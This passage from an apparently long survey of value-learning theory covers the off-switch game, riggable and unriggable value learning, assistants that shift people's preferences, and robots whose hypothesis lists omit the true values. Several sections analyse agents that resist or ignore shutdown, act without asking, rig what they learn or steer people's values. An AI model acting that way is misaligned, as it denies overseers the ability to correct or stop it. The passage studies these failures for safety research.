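Suppose the robot must plant something today and will learn for certain tomorrow whether Alice wants a meadow or a lawn. It doesn't yet know which she wants. By conservation of expected evidence, the probability it expects to give the meadow tomorrow averages 0.5, the same as today. If it acted today as one of its possible later selves would, it would plant only a meadow or only a lawn, and either choice has an expected value of 0.5. Planting half of each has an expected value of 0.55. Expecting to be certain tomorrow gives the robot no reason to copy either later self today, because the two disagree about what to plant.

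The same goes for steps it cannot undo. If making a lawn would mean removing an old apple tree, but making a meadow would not, the robot should leave the tree standing until it knows more. Arbital accepts that an agent might be careful while it learns, because it could understand that it would do better to wait before attempting anything large.

The choice of whether to stay on is different. Let A be the plan "stay on, learn, then act", and B the plan "switch off now". The robot's present comparison of the two is an average of the comparisons it might make later:

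E[U(A)] − E[U(B)] = sum over e of P(e) × (E[U(A) | e] − E[U(B) | e])

If the difference in brackets is positive for every possible result, the whole sum is positive. With perfect evidence, the robot will value A at 1 and B at 0.7 whether it learns that Alice wants a meadow or a lawn, so it can prefer A now without knowing which it will learn. Arbital's argument therefore holds for this choice. The same argument can also favor B. With the 60% source, the robot would later value A at 0.6 and B at 0.7 whichever result it got, so it should switch off now.

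The robot's later selves may also disagree about staying switched on. Suppose the only evidence is Alice's diary, which may or may not mention the garden. If it does, the robot will know what she wants. If it doesn't, the robot still won't know and will plant half of each.

| Chance that the diary settles the matter | Stay on, then plant | Stay on, but switch off if the diary is no help | Switch off now |
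|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.775 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 0.6625 | 0.775 | 0.7 |

If the robot must plant something once it has read the diary, it should stay on only if the chance of a useful entry is above one third. At 25% it should switch off, even though staying on would turn out better if the entry were useful. The robot can't decide by "behaving as if it had already updated", because it has to weigh the possible results by their probabilities.

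In the third column, the robot can also read the diary and then leave the garden to Alice if it learns nothing. Even at 25%, this is better than switching off at once. The robot then has a reason to delay switching off, but not to disable the switch permanently. In practice, that may do little to reassure someone who wants the robot off now.

### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent that has learned all it can but is still uncertain acts on the weighted average of its remaining reward functions, as michaelcohen argued. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this familiar result assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward function. The assumption does not hold when there is an off switch, because a person's decision to use it is new evidence.

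The robot has to work out the average value of every option, including switching off. Suppose it will always give each garden a probability of one half but still believes that Alice knows which she wants. Switching off is then worth 0.7 and planting half of each is worth 0.55, so it should let her take over even though its own uncertainty is permanent. If what she would do is unrelated to which reward function is right, her garden is worth at most 0.55 on average, and the robot gains nothing by deferring. Uncertainty that an agent can't resolve is therefore a reason to defer only if people can act on something that the agent can't find out.

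Arbital adds that the problem can reappear if people try to correct how the agent learns. Suppose Alice wants to change the rule by which the robot infers her wishes from her behaviour. The robot judges the change by its existing rule, and by that rule the new one may lead to a worse garden. By default, it has the same reason to resist the change as an agent with a fixed goal has to resist a new goal.

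### Is it bad for the agent to stay on?

Given the assumptions of the garden example, Alice is better off if the robot refuses to switch off, because she gets a garden worth 1 instead of 0.7. Some people who work on AI alignment conclude that the argument is a weak objection to value uncertainty. If the agent meets Shah's two conditions, that its list includes the true reward function and that it reads the evidence correctly, it resists only when resisting helps. An agent that resists when it shouldn't must have made a mistake, perhaps because its hypotheses left out the true function. They see such mistakes as a separate problem that would also affect many other approaches to alignment. They also accept that competition may favour systems that act effectively over systems that keep accurate uncertainty, but consider this another separate objection.

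Others accept this analysis but think it shows why the argument matters. People want an off switch partly because they may have got the learning procedure wrong. Uncertainty about values doesn't provide that protection once the agent has taken in all the evidence, so its designers still need a procedure that reaches the right answer in the limit. Yudkowsky agrees in his Arbital article that with such a procedure, they could let the agent improve itself at any speed. When he wrote it, around 2017, he knew of no formal proposal for one that had stood up to criticism.

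Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell objected to the suggestion that learning values merely moves the difficulty elsewhere. He said that writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress compared with guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads to the wrong values, having learned them from people would not make the agent accept being switched off. Russell maintained that the agent would accept it, for the reasons given in the off-switch paper.

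The two sides are partly answering different questions. The first reply is right that resistance does no harm if the agent learns the right values and estimates its own accuracy correctly. But the people who could switch it off may not know whether it has done so. An agent that wrongly expects an accuracy of 0.95 has the same reason to resist as one that expects it correctly. There is still some room for optimism about the period before the limit. A robot that could consult only five of the 60% sources would still let Alice take over, and some researchers hope that value learning can stay good enough for the systems in use at the time.

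Arbital looks for an agent that keeps deferring to people as it learns. Such an agent would treat people's attempts to switch it off as evidence that even its final beliefs will serve them worse than they would serve themselves. But an agent would normally update on this evidence too, and then trust the result. The article compares the desired belief to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a reliable predictor tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. It offers this as a direction for research and doesn't claim to solve the problem.

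### When the agent knows something the person does not

In the garden example, the robot stayed on because it expected to do better than Alice once it knew what she wanted. An agent may also learn facts that the person doesn't know. This can give it a reason not to ask, even if both know exactly what the person wants and the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues extended the original game to cover this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI 2025). In their version, the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. They share payoffs, and the assistant has the same three moves as before.

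In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be a legacy type, which works on 1.0, or a modern type, which works on 2.0. Only the assistant knows the type. These are the payoffs from running the code, and not running it is worth 0:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
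|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it would be worth 2. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. With modern code, she approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average of 2.5. The whole policy is worth 1.75. The assistant risks a loss of 1 on legacy code for a chance at a gain of 3 that she would have refused.

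Before the assistant has looked at the code, it knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, and it would lose nothing by leaving the decision to her. It can forecast that after looking, it will ask her only half the time. Garber and colleagues proved that always asking is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the person's, and that never asking is optimal if the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's.

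Communication can restore deference. If the assistant can tell her which type of code it has, she will approve only the two combinations that work. Always asking is then worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, more than the best policy without communication. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which the assistant defers less when it can send more messages, though still not enough to share everything it has seen.

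Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less. A second version of the example has three operating systems. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to ask about both types of code, for an expected payoff of 1. When she can see the full number, the best policy is to run one type without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge allows a better combination of decisions, which happens to involve fewer questions.

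These policies maximize the shared payoff, so deferring less does not lower it. Garber and colleagues still consider reduced deference worth studying because it is useful to understand when an assistant would avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown is desirable, and because the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. Their game lasts a single round and assumes that her giving feedback does not reduce the payoff. They suggest extending it to several rounds, which may give the assistant new reasons to avoid shutdown, and cite Arbital's article on those reasons.

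## A child who can choose which parent to ask: learners that influence what they learn

The assistants considered so far could choose what to ask and when, but their questions did not change the facts they were asking about. Whether Alice preferred quiet, for example, did not depend on what the assistant did. Some learners can influence their source of evidence, and may be able to steer themselves towards values that are easy to satisfy.

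In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied this problem using the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice. "Online" means that the agent acts on its reward function while still learning it.

### Two parents and four possible worlds

The child hesitates between a reward function that favours becoming a banker and one that favours becoming a doctor. It can ask its mother or its father, and it adopts whichever reward function the chosen parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the child would get a reward of 10 under the banker function but only 1 under the doctor function.

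Each parent will answer "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible environments, and the child has a prior over them. The child also has a learning process, a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations. This rule is part of the child's design, and it treats a parent's answer as final whether or not the answer is evidence of anything.

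### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, or the probability of each reward function, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in. For every reward function R and environment μ there must be a fixed probability P(R | μ) such that, after any complete history h,

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

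The last factor is an ordinary posterior, so learning about values becomes a kind of learning about facts.

Unriggable learning is a weaker condition. Let e(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after the complete history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point along the way, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy (a complete plan for choosing actions) the agent could follow from there.

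Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. By conservation of expected evidence, the posterior P(μ | h) averages to the agent's current probability for μ under any policy, and P(R | μ) doesn't depend on the policy. The expected probability of each reward function is therefore the same whatever the agent does.

Unriggability also makes the average reward function a martingale. For an unfinished history k, let e(k) be the expected value of e(h) at the end. Suppose the agent's next action is a, and it then observes o. Averaging over the possible observations gives

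e(k) = sum over o of P(o | k, a) × e(k, a, o)

Because e(k) is the same for every policy, this equation holds for every action a. The agent may expect to learn a lot from an action, but no action can shift its average reward function in a direction it can foresee.

If the process is riggable, e(k) depends on the policy. An agent that has settled on a policy can still calculate e(k) for it, and the result is again a martingale. But this shows only that the agent can predict the consequences of its own policy. It could have picked a different policy and expected different values.

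### Three beliefs about the parents

Armstrong and colleagues gave the child three different priors.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree, with either answer equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, with either answer equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
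| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents always agree, the world already contains one answer, and the child can discover it from either of them.

If the parents answer independently, the child's choice of whom to ask cannot change the odds, since each parent has an even chance of saying "banker". The choice can still change the result. Suppose that in environment μ the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from its mother, it becomes certain of the banker function while μ is still possible, so P(banker | μ) would have to be 1. If it hears "doctor" from its father, P(banker | μ) would have to be 0 for the same reason. No fixed probability can be both 1 and 0, so the process is not uninfluenceable. The argument applies whenever the child gives such a disagreement any probability above zero.

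With the third prior, the child knows both answers before it asks. Suppose it stays evenly split until it has heard from someone. If it asks its mother, its uncertainty about its career falls from one bit to zero, although her answer tells it nothing new about the world. It can forecast both that it will become certain and what it will become certain of. A learner that treated the mother's word as evidence, and knew what she would say, would already have adopted the banker function. The child updates only on answers it has heard, so it can choose its values by choosing whom to ask.

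### Giving up reward under every function

Armstrong and colleagues' agent values a policy by the reward function it will have at the end:

value of a policy = sum over h of P(h | policy) × (sum over R of P(R | h) × R(h))

Judging the future by present values would cause a different problem. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows this with a deliberately absurd agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and if it asks which value is right, it will act on the answer. By its present, split values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it judged each result by the values it would then have, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it would ask.

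An agent that judges its actions by the values it will hold later has a reason to learn, but if the learning process is riggable, it also has a reason to choose what it learns. The child who knows how each parent would answer asks its mother, because her answer leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1. Now suppose that asking her reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
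|---|---|---|
| Reward under the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Reward under the doctor function | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more whichever function is right. The child still asks its mother, because it compares the 9 it would earn as a would-be banker with the 1 it would earn as a would-be doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty".

They proved that an agent with an unriggable process never does this if it maximizes the value defined above. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two old functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. To prove this, they find a point where two actions lead to different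 average reward functions. They then assign rewards in the same pattern as the table, so that one action is worse under every function but leads to the function with the higher numbers. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave sensibly, but only because of the particular rewards it has.

### The experiment

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1. The agent assigns equal probability to the two functions until it enters a parent's square.

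The agents were trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error, with 1,000 runs for each setup. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. A second agent took the right function to be the one the mother would name if asked, and both agents were judged by that function.

| Belief about the parents | Ordinary agent's best plan | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the second agent |
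|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father and do what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree | Ask the father and do what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents know what the mother will say. The second agent goes to the money in one move. The ordinary agent spends five moves on a pointless question, because it becomes a banker only when it hears the answer.

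In the second row, the ordinary agent refuses to ask. Either parent would tell it to become a doctor, and being a doctor yields little reward. As long as it asks no one, it still gives a 50% chance that it should be a banker, so it values the money at 5 and the trip to get it at 4.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the move. Judged by the mother's answer, the money is worth nothing and the agent only loses 0.1 by moving. This agent would refuse even a free answer. Good's theorem on free information doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an agent that already takes foreseeable answers into account, which this one doesn't.

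The third row shows that unriggable learning can still do harm. The father is nearer, so asking him saves two moves. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong career and ends with −0.3. When they agree, it earns 9.7 or 0.7, so its true average is 0.25 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The size of this loss depends on the researchers' decision to count the mother as right, since nothing in the environment makes her a better authority than the father.

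### What the answer would have been

The second agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an agent told to maximize whatever reward function is written in an envelope. The agent cannot influence a function written an hour ago, but if the function is to be written an hour from now, the agent can write its own. The remedy is to refer instead to the function that someone would have written at that time if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

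A designer can apply this to any learning process by picking a default policy, such as "go to the mother". In each environment, the new process gives each reward function the probability that the original process would have given it if the agent had followed the default policy. These probabilities depend only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

The designer has to choose a sensible default and define it precisely. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even "asking" and "parent" are hard to define for a machine. They also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The remedy therefore requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, but much of the appeal of value learning is that people can correct the agent as it learns.

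In his 2015 paper, Armstrong proposed a different remedy that allows such changes. When the agent switches from one utility function to another, its designers adjust its total utility by a constant that cancels the gain or loss it expects from the switch. The agent then has no reason to encourage or prevent the change, and until it happens, the agent acts as though its values would never change. The drawback is that its forecasts about its future values no longer affect its choices. It has no incentive to learn, and it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present standards.

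### Reversing the answer without moving the average

Armstrong's 2015 paper also named the ethical counterpart of conservation of expected evidence "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no action change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. The child who knows what each parent will say violates this requirement, but an agent can satisfy it and still corrupt what it learns.

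In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule. If it could win half its games or lose 95% of them on purpose, reversing the rule would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.95.

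*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) had already listed cruder ways to do this. In its example, an agent thinks two utility functions equally likely and learns by asking people. It could avoid asking, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. All five options leave the expected probability of each utility function at one half.

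Reversal passes this test only because the odds are even. If the agent thought one answer had an 80% chance, reversing it would lower that answer's expected probability to 20%, which would fail the test. Randomization passes at any odds, because the agent could use a coin weighted to give the first answer 80% of the time. The agent would then expect to become certain, and its expected probability would stay at 80%, but it would destroy the information it was supposed to collect.

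The average does not capture the link between values and facts. In the chess example, the agent normally wants white to win if it plays white, and the reversal breaks this link without changing the overall odds. Armstrong therefore proposed a stronger condition in 2015, on the probability of each utility function given any fact. If the fact is "the coin lands heads", the probability of wanting white to win is 1 without the reversal and 0 with it, so the condition rules out the reversal. If the fact is what people would have said when left alone, the condition also rules out both robots. When the fact is a complete description of the environment, the condition comes very close to uninfluenceability. Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that satisfies it and suspected it might be too strong to be useful.

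Unriggability is weaker than uninfluenceability, but Armstrong and colleagues proved that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of environments is large enough. For the parents who answer independently, however, the equivalent process has to use odd reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the right function becomes one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that the original child was discovering which of its two careers was right.

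### Desire reflection

Philosophers have a similar principle for desires. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argued that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He called one version of this Desire Reflection, which requires something to seem as desirable now as one expects it to seem later. It extends the reflection principle from beliefs to desires.

In Arntzenius's example, a person gets orange juice every morning by default. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay another 10 cents to switch back. A merchant could take 20 cents from her and leave her with the orange juice she would have had anyway. She could avoid this by refusing the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds such predictable shifts in desire deeply worrying.

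The principle allows tastes to change, so someone may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow. But she violates it if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

Arntzenius relied only on a weaker rule, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that updating on evidence should not by itself produce such a shift. You should follow the advice of a friend who shares your values and has learned more than you, and your better-informed future self is like that friend. A reader of Armstrong's 2016 post noted that conservation of expected ethics is roughly this weaker rule. The child's mistake is to treat its future self as better informed, when a self who became a banker because the child chose to ask its mother knows nothing that the child doesn't know now.

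### When people's values change

In the parent example, the agent influences what it learns, but the parents' opinions stay fixed. An assistant that talks to people may also change what they value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from people's judgements, acknowledges that preferences drift constantly with experience. Yet according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalized assistants take the preferences they currently infer as their target.

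*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases formally by treating a person's reward function as part of the situation, which an agent's actions can change. In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He would rate the first step of this at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates every later step at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them would therefore convert him whenever there are more than two steps. A system that used his initial preferences throughout would leave him alone, but if he had started as a believer, it would keep showing him the theories and he would remain one. The paper compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

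Recent evidence suggests that conversations with AI models can unintentionally shift people's reported values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Before writing one piece of advice, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them reason without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. Afterwards, everyone rated values from 1 to 6 in a questionnaire. Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a model shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal over social values, mostly because they gave more weight to values such as achievement and power. All three models moved people in much the same direction.

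One task later, the difference from the readers was close to zero. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers, whose scores kept drifting up. The conversations took longer than the reading, so the study can't separate the effect of talking from that of spending more time on the dilemma. The study also measured what people reported, which may differ from what they would choose.

Even a temporary shift matters to an agent that learns values by asking. The agent could give people the questionnaire before a conversation or straight after it, and the study suggests that the answers would differ in a predictable direction. The learning process would then be riggable, because its expected result would depend on the agent's actions.

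There is less evidence about longer use. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people seek advice from language models every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization, but people with personalized models differed in how they sought advice and shared information. These results concern attitudes and behaviour towards AI, so they don't show that people's broader values changed.

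Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems inevitably influence preferences and that designers should limit how they do it. One limit they propose is that people should endorse the course of events according to the preferences they end up with. The man who became a believer would presumably pass this test, since he is now glad that the system converted him. Kanwal and Tran combine the test with other limits, including on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and those would have to provide most of the protection in his case. They offer the framework as a starting point and leave much of it unspecified.

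### What future certainty means when the target moves

Suppose Alice has a 5% chance each month of switching between preferring quiet and preferring a low price. If the assistant is 80% sure in January that she prefers quiet, it expects to be only 77% sure in February that she prefers quiet then, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. This predictable fall is consistent with the martingale property because "Alice prefers quiet in January" and "Alice prefers quiet in February" are different statements, and the assistant expects its confidence in each to stay the same on average. Arntzenius's remark about bananas and oranges relies on the same distinction.

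However, the forecast of growing certainty no longer holds for her current preference. An assistant that was certain in January would be 95% sure in February, and its variance would rise from zero to 0.0475. The limit of 0.722 bits on what it could expect to learn about a fixed preference no longer applies either. If it asks once a month and her answers are right 80% of the time, it can expect to learn at least 0.056 bits from each question, however long it has known her. The expected total passes 0.722 bits by the thirteenth question and keeps growing, so natural drift gives an assistant a lasting reason to consult people.

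Influencing Alice's preference can remove the assistant's reason to ask about it. Suppose that showing her only bargains would make it 99% likely that she prefers a low price next month. The assistant could then forecast a variance of about 0.01 for next month's preference without learning anything about what she wants today. It would also expect to gain little by asking her, because it could already predict her answer. An overseer could not tell from the assistant's confidence alone whether it had learned her preference or produced it.

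A forecast of certainty about Alice's values therefore has to specify which values it concerns. If it concerns what she wants today, ordinary evidence can make the assistant more certain, but an assistant that keeps acting on the result risks locking in a preference she may outgrow. If it concerns what she will want next year, the forecast depends on the assistant's own plans. If it concerns what she would have come to want without the assistant, the assistant can't influence the answer, but once it has influenced Alice, asking her later may not reveal it. A control group, like the readers in the study by Rahman and colleagues, can show how a conversation shifts people's answers on average, but not what Alice herself would have said.

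## A robot whose list of possible values leaves out the true one

Every forecast so far has assumed that Alice's true reward function is on the agent's list of hypotheses. Shah doubted that a designer could be sure of this. An agent whose list leaves out the true reward function can still correctly forecast that it will become certain, but it will be certain of a false one.

### Two hypotheses and a third preference

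Suppose a booking robot considers only two hypotheses, that Alice wants a quiet hotel and that she wants a low price, and gives each a probability of one half. It assumes her answers match her preference 80% of the time. In fact, she wants a short walk to the station. The station hotels she knows are fairly quiet, so she says "quiet" 60% of the time and "low price" 40% of the time.

Each "quiet" multiplies the odds in favour of quiet by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each "low price" divides them by 4. The logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by ln 4, or 1.386, and its average movement per question is

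0.6 × 1.386 − 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.277

After 50 questions, a typical record contains 30 answers of "quiet" and 20 of "low price". The odds are then 4 to the power of 10, about a million to one, in favour of the "quiet" hypothesis, which is false. There is also a 6% chance that the robot ends up favouring the "low price" hypothesis, which is equally false.

Before the first question, the robot would have forecast that 50 answers would cut its variance from 0.25 to almost nothing, and they did. It expected about 40 of the answers to agree. Only 30 did, but that still gave it odds of a million to one, which is more than enough for it to make the booking.

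The robot also loses its reason to defer to Alice. Suppose a quiet room far from the station is worth 10 if she wants quiet and −10 if she wants a low price. The robot can let her decide, with the same 20% chance that she errs. At the start, letting her decide is worth 3 and choosing alone is worth 0, so Δ is 3. After the fifty questions, the robot estimates that letting her decide is worth about 8 and booking alone about 10, so Δ is −2. But the room is actually worth −10 to her because of the walk, and letting her decide would save her 8 on average. If she objects to the booking, the robot counts the objection as one more wrong answer and books the room anyway, because the odds that she wants quiet only fall from about 1,050,000 to one to about 262,000 to one.

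### Where the belief goes

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to a posterior when the truth may lie outside the model. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe such a set for a wide class of models. It contains the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that really generates the data. Alice's answers diverge from the quiet hypothesis by

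0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.151 bits

and from the low-price hypothesis by 0.551 bits. The difference is 0.4 bits a question, which is the drift of 0.277 in natural logarithms. The robot ends up with whichever hypothesis predicts her answers less badly, however badly that is.

The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles. That would happen here if Alice said "quiet" exactly half the time. The log-odds would wander without drift, and the robot would alternate forever between being nearly certain of quiet and nearly certain of a low price.

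An onlooker using Augenblick and Rabin's test would eventually notice those swings. The test is much less useful when Alice says "quiet" 60% of the time, because the total squared movement of the robot's belief then averages about 0.98. That is nearly four times the 0.25 the robot expects, but still far below the 2.69 that would count as suspicious in a single run.

### Why the robot expects to be right

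A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any infinite test set of days, as long as the rule for including a day uses only what the forecaster knew the day before.

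Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected gap between an outcome and its forecast is zero, whatever has happened so far. In his proof, Dawid divides each gap by the number of days tested up to that point and adds up the results. The running total is a martingale with bounded variance, so it converges, which implies that the average gap goes to zero.

Once the robot is sure that Alice wants quiet, it forecasts "quiet" with probability 0.8 but hears it only 60% of the time. It gives probability zero to that frequency continuing for ever. Even the first fifty answers should surprise it, since its prior probability for a split as even as 30 to 20 was less than 0.001. But conditionalization only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, so a surprise that counts against all of them doesn't make the robot less certain.

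Berk's result implies that a robot can become certain even when its list of possible values leaves out the true one. Dawid's implies that the robot must expect its forecasts to be well calibrated when it becomes certain. The robot therefore can't use any forecast derived from its prior to detect that it will become certain of the wrong values.

Dawid found this troubling because he thought a sensible forecaster with a long record of poor calibration would, and should, revise or replace the prior, though he conceded that doing so is "intrinsically incoherent". Joseph Kadane replied in a comment that a complete prior already specifies how its owner would respond to every possible record, so there is no obvious reason to revise it later. He added that nobody could write down a complete prior. Dawid had left open whether a coherent prior could account for its own calibration and so avoid the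 conflict. Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that checking and revising models is a crucial part of good Bayesian work, although it falls outside the Bayesian theory of confirmation. A value learner therefore needs something other than conditionalization to check whether its list of possible values is incomplete.

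### Robots that disobey for the wrong reason

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how an incomplete list of possible values affects a robot's deference. In their simulations, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would like better. Each action has ten features, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot estimates the weights from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

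If the robot's model includes the right features, it serves the person it works for better than a robot that obeys every order, because it learns to ignore her mistakes. If some features are missing, it disobeys more often than it should, and she can end up worse off than if it had obeyed every order. Extra, irrelevant features are much safer, because they make the robot more obedient and it still reaches the best possible result in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards a more complex model.

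They also give a small example of an order a robot will never follow. Three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the single best one. If the person orders it for a reason the features leave out, such as the walk to the station, the robot will do something else from the first day.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that the error can also undermine shutdown commands. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot helps a person whose reward function only she knows. The reward in Carey's game depends on a parameter that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward formula.

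| Option | True reward if the parameter is 0 | True reward if it is 1 | Faulty robot's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 2 | −50 | 2 or 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than it could get otherwise. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the parameter is 1, so the person loses 50. Her average is −1.05 even if everything else goes perfectly. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot would ignore it. The robot has the correct prior over the parameter and may be unsure of the parameter's value, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to defer, since neither value on its list would make shutting down the better choice.

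If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person can secure an average of 0.9. But when Carey let the robot take a route on which the button did not work, a faulty robot took it and the average became negative again. He concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly argues that a small, fixed set of utilities is enough to guarantee that an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied.

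### A complete list with the wrong model of the person

Recent work suggests that including the true goal is not enough either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analysed a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while the other shape allows a block on the side or on top. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. If it gives the true shape a probability b, the most that her side placement can do is raise this to

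2b / (1 + b)

Her move raises the robot's belief in the right shape from 0.3 to only 0.46, so the robot still builds the wrong one. If it starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, nothing she can do will stop it. To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that interprets her moves as attempts to tell it something. In the class of games they study, she can then convey any goal in one move, whatever the robot believed before.

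More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed link between a person's values and her actions can produce very large errors in the reward function inferred from her behaviour. Adding more reward functions to the list would not correct the assumed link.

### Longer lists

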